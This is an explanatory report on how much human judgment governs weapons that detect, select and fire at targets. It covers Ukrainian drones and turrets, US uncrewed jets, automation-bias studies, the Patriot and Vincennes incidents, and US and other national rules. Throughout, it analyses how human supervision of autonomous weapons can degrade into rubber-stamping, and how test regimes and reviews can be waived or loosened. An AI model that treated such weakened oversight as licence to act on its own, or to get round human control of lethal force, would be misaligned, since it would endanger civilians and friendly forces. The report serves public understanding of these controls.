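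Fedorov says in Kurir's *UKRAJINA NAPADA TEHNO-ORUŽJEM, SA KIJEVOM NEMA ŠALE* that drones now take part in more than 95 percent of strikes, while CSIS gives a figure of roughly 80 percent. In nearly all documented drone strikes, a person chose the target. Meduza wrote in August 2026 that armies had so far used machine vision at scale only to lock onto targets that operators had already picked. The National Guard developer who said both sides rarely used full autonomy expected that to change within 18 months, or by late 2027.

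The known cases are probably an undercount, because an autonomous strike looks much like any other from the ground. The Bakhmut test stayed out of the news for two years, until the drone maker talked about it. The largest uncertainty is about Ukraine's middle-strike drones, which by some descriptions mark vehicles themselves. Analysts counted 130 of these drones' strikes in May 2026. If even a tenth of them went ahead without a person confirming the mark, there were more autonomous attacks that month than there are publicly reported cases of autonomous drones killing people.

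## Turrets, interceptors and uncrewed jets that fire under supervision

Some targets arrive so fast that armed forces let a machine aim and fire while a person either approves each shot or only watches and can stop it. Navies and armies have defended ships and bases against missiles this way for decades. In 2026 similar systems appeared in machine-gun turrets around Kyiv, in small drones that chase other drones, and in uncrewed American jets.

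### Ten seconds to stop a missile

A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears on radar 3 kilometres away arrives in ten seconds. The defenders can't use all of that time. Suppose a ship's gun must hit the missile at least 600 metres out, so that the fragments fall short. The missile crosses that line after eight seconds, and the machinery needs some of those seconds for itself. These figures are illustrative:

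- 2 seconds for the radar to confirm the object and calculate its path
- 1 second to swing the gun
- 2 seconds of firing
- 0.6 seconds for the last rounds to travel 600 metres

That leaves 2.4 seconds for a person to notice the warning, understand it and approve. If a second missile arrived at the same moment, swinging and firing again would take another three seconds, leaving no time for the person.

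Slower targets leave much more time, even with the same gun and the same 3 kilometres of warning.

| Incoming object | Speed | Time until it is 600 m away | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 300 m/s | 8 s | 2.4 s |
| Jet-powered drone | 111 m/s (400 km/h) | 22 s | 16 s |
| Propeller-driven drone | 50 m/s (180 km/h) | 48 s | 42 s |

Earlier warning also gives the person more time to judge. If the radar detected the missile at 10 kilometres, the person would have about 26 seconds. A better radar can therefore add more time for judgement than a faster gun can, although a sea-skimming missile stays below the horizon until it is close.

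When there is no time to approve each shot, a person has to approve a rule beforehand. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American systems that can work this way, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles towards them. In their manual identification modes, a person labels each radar track friendly, unknown or hostile. In a more automated mode, the software identifies the threats and a person orders each engagement. In the most automated mode, the system fires at anything that meets set parameters unless a person halts it.

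In that last mode the software selects the target. The crew makes its main decision earlier, when someone sets the parameters and switches the mode on.

### Gun turrets against drones

Ukraine's turrets shoot at slower targets, but their guns have a short range. A jet drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour crosses the last kilometre in nine seconds. The operator may have longer than that to decide if radar or observers have followed the drone for minutes before it comes within range.

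Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology cluster, has developed a turret that detects and tracks a drone and calculates its path. The operator then confirms with one button press, according to Censor.NET's *AI turret for intercepting enemy drones has seen combat use*. More than ten units were using the turret at the time. It also works against fibre-optic drones, which jamming can't stop.

It is less clear who fires the newer turrets around Kyiv. President Zelensky announced on 4 October 2026 that Ukraine had installed twelve of them. The next day, air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said that turrets had shot down their first jet drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* paraphrases the same briefing and describes the turrets as opening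 fire "without direct operator intervention". The quotations in UNN's *Air Force reported the first shootdowns of Russian jet-powered drones by turrets* cover machine vision and the guns' short range, but not who approves a shot. By contrast, a headline in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants an AI-driven army* states that "humans still pull the trigger".

Both could be true if the turrets have more than one mode, as Aegis and Patriot do. If Babel's paraphrase is accurate, a turret in its automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions, even though its intended targets have nobody on board. The danger to people is that a turret could mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone, or that bullets that miss could land in the city.

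Ihnat also said that artificial intelligence had "eliminated human error". That may be true of the aiming, since few gunners could lead a jet drone accurately by hand. But people can still make mistakes in deciding where to put a turret, what it may shoot at and when to switch it on.

### Interceptor drones

An interceptor drone chases another drone and destroys it by ramming it or exploding nearby. The Ukrainian firm F-Drones makes one called LITAVR, which soldiers already use against Shahed-type drones. Censor.NET's *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works on LITAVR* (2026) describes the last part of an interception. The software highlights a target up to 2 kilometres away, depending on the weather. The operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button marked "Intercept". The drone then steers itself, but the operator can still control its thrust and detonate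 it.

In this arrangement, a person selects and authorises the target, and software does the aiming. The operator also has some time to reconsider. LITAVR has a top speed of 300 kilometres an hour, so it needs 60 seconds to close a 2-kilometre gap when chasing a drone that flies at 180 kilometres an hour, but only 15 seconds if the two meet head-on. It can't catch a 400-kilometre-an-hour jet drone from behind, and head-on it would close the same gap in about ten seconds.

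LITAVR drones have carried this guidance since March 2026, and dozens of other companies are working on similar systems. Manufacturers often see this guidance as a step towards full autonomy. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor goes further. According to The Cipher Brief, it was designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. A person would authorise a kind of target in advance, and the software would select the individual drones.

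### Uncrewed jets

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside crewed fighters. On 17 June 2026 it ordered two designs into production, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) describes the aircraft as semi-autonomous and reports that the Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. The software that will fly them is a separate purchase, and the Air Force plans to pick one main supplier by summer 2027. The aircraft's behaviour could therefore change a good deal without altering the airframe.

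On 15 July 2026 a YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, reports that the missile was inert and the target existed only in software. Anduril's Mark Shushnar said in La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026) that the aircraft took off, the company's software found the target, an operator ordered the attack, and the aircraft fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) adds that the operator was on the ground and that the fire order was the only human intervention, after which the computer released the missile.

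The software proposed a target, a person chose to attack it, and the machine fired. The YFQ-42A fired its own first missile in a test that the Air Force announced in late November (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*).

DVIDS, the American military's media service, published the official statement on the July test as *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026). The statement describes weapon release in two ways that are not easy to reconcile. In the first, only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. In the second, General Dale White says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

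Whether these agree depends on how broad the parameters are. A pilot who designates one aircraft on a screen has selected the target, even if the jet handles the approach and the timing. But if the pilot authorises attacks on any hostile fighter in a certain area for ten minutes, the software selects the targets. The July test had one target and one fire order, so it can't show which method the Air Force will use in combat.

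The test was also easier for the human than combat would be, because the operator was on the ground and had only one aircraft to supervise. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave a YFQ-44A tactical instructions in flight, which its software carried out. A fighter pilot who does this in combat must also fly their own aircraft and stay alive. Some versions of the AIM-120 can reach targets more than 100 kilometres away, so the pilot will often approve an attack on a radar track that the software has labelled, without being able to see the target.

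| Weapon | Who selects the target | Who authorises the attack | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis or Patriot, semi-automatic | Person, from threats the software identifies | Person, for each target | Machine, on a person's order |
| Aegis or Patriot, automatic | Software | Person, in advance, through set parameters | Machine, unless a person halts it |
| Brave1 turret | Person, by confirming what the software has found | Person, for each target | Turret, after one press |
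| Newer turrets around Kyiv | Accounts differ | Accounts differ | Turret |
| LITAVR | Person | Person, for each target | Person commits the drone, which steers itself |
| Octopus | Software | Person, in advance | Drone |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 test | Person, after the software found the target | Person | Aircraft, on the person's order |

### What a supervisor needs

A person can press a button to authorise an attack without having assessed it. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), effective supervision requires the operator to understand what the system is doing and what it is likely to do next. The operator also needs the authority to intervene, enough time, and few enough systems to watch.

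The software's settings can determine how long a supervisor has to approve a response, as a simulation in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) shows. In the simulation, a group of drones and ground robots detects an intruder and waits for a supervisor's permission to respond. The researchers delayed the permission by 0, 5, 10 or 20 seconds and ran each version 20 times. The response went ahead in every run with a delay of up to 10 seconds and in none with a delay of 20 seconds.

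The cause was that the software treats a confirmed threat as valid only for a limited time. The intruder stayed in the camera's view for about 8.5 seconds, and by the time the late permission arrived, the confirmation had expired and the camera had not produced a new one. A longer expiry time would give the supervisor longer to think, but the machine might then act on old information. The study recommends setting the expiry time according to how long people need to decide. If an engineer sets it according to the sensors alone, the supervisor may have to approve at once or lose the target.

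### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, people may accept a machine's suggestion too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It can lead them to act on a wrong suggestion or miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

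In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages are based on all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

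The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77 percent right in practice, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and so had good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

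Both groups also rejected correct AI advice in about 44 to 45 percent of trials, by the paper's count. This figure is harder to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. It covers 516 cadet trials, almost as many as the roughly 524 easy rounds in which cadets should have received AI advice.

The label on the source's testing had a clearer effect on cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it wasn't. The paper treats this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so a manufacturer's assurances could presumably sway trained officers too.

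The experiment also differed from operating a turret or an interceptor because the cadets made their own judgement before they saw the machine's. A LITAVR operator sees a target that software has already highlighted, which probably makes independent judgement harder. Nobody in the experiment had to stop a machine that was about to fire, so the results provide little evidence of how well people supervise an automatic mode.

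An earlier version of the experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) by Horowitz and Kahn, had 9,000 participants in nine countries. It found that people with a little knowledge of AI were prone to overconfidence in it, and that reliance on AI doesn't fall steadily as people learn more. A short introductory course for operators could therefore make overconfidence worse.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

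During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two coalition aircraft, killing the two crew of a British Tornado and the pilot of an American F/A-18. The system had misclassified both aircraft.

The Army's guidance made automatic mode the default. But Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's Patriot friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack without catching that the track had been wrongly identified.

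In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found human and machine failures, including unsuitable displays, software and operating procedures. Critics said crew training had relied on rote drills and left little room for judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged crews to trust it. The Navy used very similar technology but had more people check each track and warned them in training about faulty equipment. The value of human approval therefore depends heavily on how an organisation trains its crews to use it.

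### When targets outnumber the people

The war in Ukraine has produced a stronger argument that human approval can become a formality. According to The Cipher Brief, Avengers, the recognition software in Ukraine's battlefield command system, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Ukrainian officials say people still validate the targets, but the publication asks when that validation becomes a fiction, as exhausted analysts approve recommendations they can't properly check.

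This worry predates the war's AI systems. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a 2021 warning by the researchers Bode and Watts that a human in the loop might end up pressing a confirmation button with little idea of what the system is doing or why.

Whether human approval is meaningful also depends on how many people review the targets. At 12,000 targets a week, one analyst working day and night would have 50 seconds for each, while 20 analysts on duty at all times could give each almost 17 minutes. Approval becomes a formality when an army doesn't assign enough people to keep up with the targets, or buys the software in order to use fewer people. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people with the Pentagon's Maven targeting system matched the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in 2003. Some of the work saved was surely clerical, but if those 2,000 jobs also involved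 judgement, there are now far fewer people to exercise it.

Gaza is the usual example of human approval becoming a formality, and The Cipher Brief cites it too, but the evidence is disputed. The West Point paper says that early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to review targets from the Lavender system were probably wrong, and that the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept was what mattered. If so, the important human decision was the choice of that threshold, which applied to thousands of people.

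The speed of an attack is harder to address by adding staff. On the night of 7–8 October 2026, Russia attacked Ukraine with 142 drones, 82 of them jet-powered, according to UA.News' *The Navy showed how the Sargan 3000 maritime drone took down* (2026). If the drones arrived evenly over 12 hours, one would come about every five minutes, and a small team could consider each. But if 20 reached one city within a minute, a single supervisor would have three seconds for each. Adding supervisors helps only if each watches a separate part of the sky.

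The argument is therefore strongest for defence against a massed attack, where delay can get people killed and the targets are machines. It is much weaker for attacks on vehicles and people on the ground, where The Cipher Brief's own figures suggest there is time for proper review if an army is willing to staff it.

### Making approval mean something

One remedy is for people to decide earlier, when they have time to think. A commander can restrict an automatic turret to a certain area, certain hours and a narrow class of target, such as small objects flying low and fast along a route closed to friendly aircraft. But these limits can go out of date, for instance if a friendly helicopter has to divert through the area.

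The Cipher Brief proposes that armed forces state, for each type of mission, what role people have in decisions and what speed or safety is given up as a result. People would still approve slow, high-stakes decisions individually, while weapons could act autonomously under supervision against massed drones. This is sensible, but an army under pressure could redefine a slow decision as urgent. The written statement would at least make that change visible.

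Training is another remedy, and Kahn and colleagues recommend formal qualification standards for operators. Earlier research found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies, and training has to overcome this tendency. An operator who has seen 500 correct suggestions in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Armies could plant false targets in exercises and count how many the crew rejects. This would also measure whether approval is working, which an operator's presence alone doesn't show.

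Weapons also differ in what happens when the crew does nothing. A LITAVR does nothing until the operator presses a button, so an inattentive operator lets a Shahed through. A Patriot in automatic mode fires unless someone stops it, so a crew that is inattentive or learns of the attack too late may let it shoot down a friendly aircraft. Which failure is worse depends on the incoming threat and what other aircraft are nearby. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with drone swarms in emergencies, sets out questions that apply equally to weapons: whether operators can always see, contest and stop what the system does, what it keeps doing if the link fails, and what it records.

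Finally, the software could show how uncertain it is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when the AI seemed confident, and they generally gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy in that experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction.

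Only part of that carries over to weapons. Sending doubtful targets to a person is a good use of limited attention. Letting the machine attack whenever its confidence is high is much more dangerous, because an enemy can build convincing decoys, and a high-confidence error about an airliner does far more harm than one about a news story. Showing operators a high confidence score may also make them less careful when the machine is wrong.

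### Would a tested machine do better than a tired crew?

Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, note that fatigue, distress and mental overload slow drone crews' reactions and lead to mistakes, while AI is immune to such strain.

In the best-known case of a machine being right when its crew was wrong, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a descending military one. If they had accepted the system's data, the passengers would probably have lived. The Patriot deaths are evidence against trusting the machine, and neither case is enough to estimate an error rate.

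Combining a person with a machine doesn't necessarily improve performance. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that showing professional radiologists an AI's predictions didn't improve their performance on average. People can still be worth including if they have information the machine lacks. For example, an air-defence crew may have heard on the radio that a damaged friendly aircraft is returning without its identification signal.

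The case for letting machines aim is already strong, and the first jet drones shot down by turrets support it. A fair test of how well software chooses targets would give the same recordings to the software and to crews at the end of a long shift, then count the errors of both. No manufacturer or armed force behind these weapons appears to have published such a comparison.

Proving that a machine rarely makes mistakes also takes a lot of testing. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, testers need about

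n = 3 ÷ p

trials without a single error. Showing that a system mistakes fewer than one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for an enemy would therefore take about 3,000 flawless trials. A handful of successful missile shots can show that a weapon works, but it can't show that the weapon is safe to leave in automatic mode.

The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the weapon will operate. Patriot's reputation came from 1991, when its crews were mainly watching for Iraqi missiles. In 2003 Iraq's air force stayed on the ground, so practically every aircraft the crews saw was friendly, and wrongly labelling one as hostile would almost certainly endanger their own side. An army that relies on a machine's test record would have to repeat the tests whenever the mix of air traffic changes that much.

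## National rules on when a weapon may choose its target

American rules treat an automatic gun that defends a base against drones more leniently than a drone that searches a road for trucks, although software selects the target in both cases. The distinction comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. Few governments have published anything as detailed. Several have said that a person always decides, but this is hard to check without a written procedure.

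Officials sometimes describe their rules as stricter than they are, and a unit at the front may do something that neither the rules nor the officials allow. It therefore helps to consider each country's written rules, its officials' statements and its forces' actions separately.

### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

The Department of Defense doesn't define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that its directive requires. The directive allows an operator to exercise that judgment by choosing a particular truck, or a commander to exercise it an hour earlier by deciding where a weapon may search for targets, for how long and of what kind.

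Under one of the more concrete requirements, a weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for further instructions. A drone that has lost its link can't ask, so it would have to break off. The controls must also make clear which actions are left to the operator and which the machine will perform, and how to switch each function on and off.

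Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. A weapon that finds and kills people without anyone approving the attack could in principle pass the review.

The directive also does not require a human in the loop, though officials have claimed that it does. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official describes it as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive includes a category for operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The official may have meant only that a person activates the weapon and is accountable for its use, which is a much weaker assurance.

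### Which weapons need senior approval

In the United States, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before forces receive it for operational use. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition must approve it the second time.

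At the first stage, these officials check the design and plans. They ask, among other things, whether the way the weapon selects targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. At the second stage, they look for evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, that crews understand its limits, and that developers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

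Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

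The table applies these rules to weapons like those in earlier sections, supposing that American forces wanted to buy them.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a vehicle the pilot marked | No | A person selects the target |
| The same drone, with a mode in which it searches for vehicles itself | Yes | One autonomous mode is enough |
| Supervised turret that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | Exempt defence against equipment |
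| The same turret with nobody able to stop it | Yes | The exemption requires an operator |
| The same turret, set to fire at people | Yes | The exemption covers only equipment |
| Supervised drone that searches a road for military trucks | Yes | It attacks, rather than defending something nearby |

The second row matters most for small drones. The 2023 version omits the 2012 ban on picking a new target after the link fails, but its definitions have much the same effect. A drone designed to pick a new target then doesn't count as semi-autonomous, so it needs the senior review.

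A manufacturer could add such a mode to an existing drone through a software update. The directive covers this case by requiring a review when a modification makes a weapon autonomous. A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Someone has to decide whether a change is large enough to require a new review, and the people who want the update are likely to think it is too small.

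The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense when a crew has two seconds to decide how to respond to a missile. But a crewed aircraft also counts as equipment, so a weapon restricted to targeting equipment can still kill people. The Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were defending against missiles, and a similar system would probably qualify for the exemption today. Senior officials therefore review least closely the kind of weapon with the best-documented record of killing the wrong people.

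Any of the four senior officials may also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for the waiver.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used the review. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 congressional finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it under the 2012 version. The procedure may have discouraged developers, nobody may have had a weapon ready, or developers may have designed their weapons to count as semi-autonomous. In the last case, the review would have succeeded in one sense, because it would have kept target selection with people.

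### Testing without a pass mark

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive requires realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, and a search for unexpected behaviour. Testers must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram a system's AI with new data. If the software changes after the first operational tests, they must test the system again to make sure the update hasn't weakened a safety feature.

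The directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An official could comply by accepting 300 flawless trials, which support an error rate below about one in 100, or by demanding 3,000.

This flexibility is defensible because a single limit on errors would not suit every kind of mistake. Mistaking a decoy for a missile wastes ammunition, while mistaking an airliner for one kills hundreds of people. But the Pentagon could set different limits for different weapons and publish at least some of them. Otherwise, outsiders have to trust that the level of error it considers "acceptable" hasn't risen under wartime pressure.

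### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive governs weapons, and a separate document, the joint targeting doctrine, lays out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg described its contents that June in a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

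According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as those where a human initiates actions. It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", known as having a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

This is a forecast about future forces and doesn't exempt any weapon from the directive. But doctrine shapes what officers train for and what they ask industry to build. The same document warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. The latest public version dates from 2018.

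A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis. The statement could be true if the official didn't count those systems' older, rule-based software as AI, but then it wouldn't cover some of the weapons that the directive was written to control.

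### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that.

The Pentagon seems to have missed the deadline. The Washington Post reported, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, that no new version had appeared by the end of September. None was publicly known in early December either, so the 2023 text remains the last published version. The Pentagon may have revised it without publishing the changes, and part of the new policy may stay secret because the memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

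The memorandum only roughly indicates what a revision might change. It requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a supervisor can do without having selected the target. The public text does not require a person to choose targets, but it also does not tell the Pentagon to abandon human judgment, and commanders remain accountable for keeping the use of AI within the law.

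According to the Post's sources, American and Russian diplomats meeting in Geneva in early September removed from a draft international text a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI. It would be odd for the Pentagon to write the same requirement into its own directive a few months later, though a government may oppose an international rule that it follows at home.

The annual review could matter more than any single change to the directive, whose first version lasted more than ten years. Officials can now update the rule as the technology changes, but those who find it inconvenient also get a chance each year to loosen it.

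### Project Agincourt

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* presents the command as part of a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones.

The command doesn't exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president could create it under existing law, but the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with more limited buying powers.

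Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a one-page memo dated 30 November. The memo set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations. According to the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed forces. Vincent does not mention who selects their targets.

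That omission isn't evidence of a change in policy, because a memo about deadlines is unlikely to include one. The plans for testing are more relevant. In a letter of 19 October, the project's leaders wrote that the Pentagon would choose which systems to buy in quantity based on competitions, exercises and combat performance, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a good test of whether a drone hits things but a poor test of whether it avoids hitting the wrong ones, since a crew may never learn what a destroyed vehicle was carrying. The directive requires testing however the Pentagon buys a weapon, so in principle a new buying method can't replace that testing.

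ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that an order of 28 September calls for faster ordinary reviews of counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders must weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using the weapon.

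These rules are reasonable for a jammer, or for a gun that another service has already tested. But a supervised turret defending a base is exempt from the senior review, so the ordinary safety and legal reviews are the main check on it. Ten days is a short time for a lawyer to learn how a turret distinguishes a drone from a light aircraft, unless the testers have already answered that question well.

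### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to hold the Pentagon to a stricter limit than the directive's. It would not let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

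Anthropic's argument was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models weren't dependable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. But he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

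Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using AI in weapons without human involvement. They objected to a company having a veto. They thought that the law and an elected government should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker might object during an operation.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide what the military may do later than about what it should do in 2026. The Pentagon's worry about dependence is serious, since somebody else slowed down the satellite link of Ukraine's interceptor crews in October. But a buyer knows about a limit in a contract beforehand, unlike one imposed during a battle, and can buy something else for the excluded use.

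Anthropic could have relied on the directive to keep an unready model out of a weapon. That would have meant trusting a review that has no published pass mark and can be waived in urgent cases. Four months later, the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. OpenAI relied on Pentagon policy in roughly this way. It says its agreement with the Pentagon bars the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit will change if the policy does.

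The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position in the dispute, though it doesn't name Anthropic. It requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. An agency can grant exceptions for up to a year.

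Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude among the Pentagon's tools in the war against Iran. The Post, as relayed by RTVI, reported that the military used Claude to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is compatible with Anthropic's limit if people then decided which targets to attack, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons doesn't ensure that they had time to examine each one properly.

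A refusal like Anthropic's would do little to stop small drones from choosing targets, because an army can train the narrow recognition program they need without help from a large AI company. Suppliers' limits have more effect on the software that sorts intelligence and assigns targets to many weapons at once.

### Britain and Ukraine

Britain's published policy is closer to the American one than its officials' statements might suggest. Officials have said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but that involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance.

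In practice, crews choose the targets of Britain's large armed drones. Some Royal Navy ships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Britain has reportedly been reconsidering whether a person must choose each target. Letting offensive drones choose their own targets would be a large change in practice, but it might not need a new written rule, because people could still be "involved" by setting the area and the class of target.

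Ukraine's stated rule is stricter. Its defence ministry says that a human operator makes the final decision on both selecting and engaging a target, which would rule out a drone that hunts for trucks unsupervised. However, this is a description on a ministry web page, and Ukraine doesn't appear to have published a directive that defines the terms, names the officials who approve exceptions or sets out the tests.

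Ukrainian practice mostly matches the statement, because pilots mark the targets in the great majority of strikes. The reported exceptions are the test near Bakhmut, the Octopus interceptor, possibly some middle-strike drones, and systems that Ukraine's former defence minister says the country is testing in Crimea.

Ukraine could reconcile some of this with its rule by applying the rule only to attacks on people or on vehicles carrying them. An interceptor that rams a drone with no one aboard raises few of the concerns behind the rule. The tests in Crimea are harder to reconcile with it, unless a person still confirms each target.

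### Russia, China and Israel

These three governments have published much less about how their forces decide who selects a target.

Russia has told other governments that people should keep control of weapons, but insists that each state decide what form that control takes. This position allows almost any arrangement, including one in which a commander picks an area and software chooses and attacks the targets within it. Russia has probably gone at least that far with the V2U and Molniya drones.

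China's diplomats have proposed banning only weapons that are lethal, operate without human intervention through the whole process, can't be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that people don't expect. A weapon would have to meet all five conditions, so adding an off switch would exempt it. The proposal therefore reveals little about what China's own forces may do, and China hasn't fought a recent war in which outsiders could observe how it uses drones.

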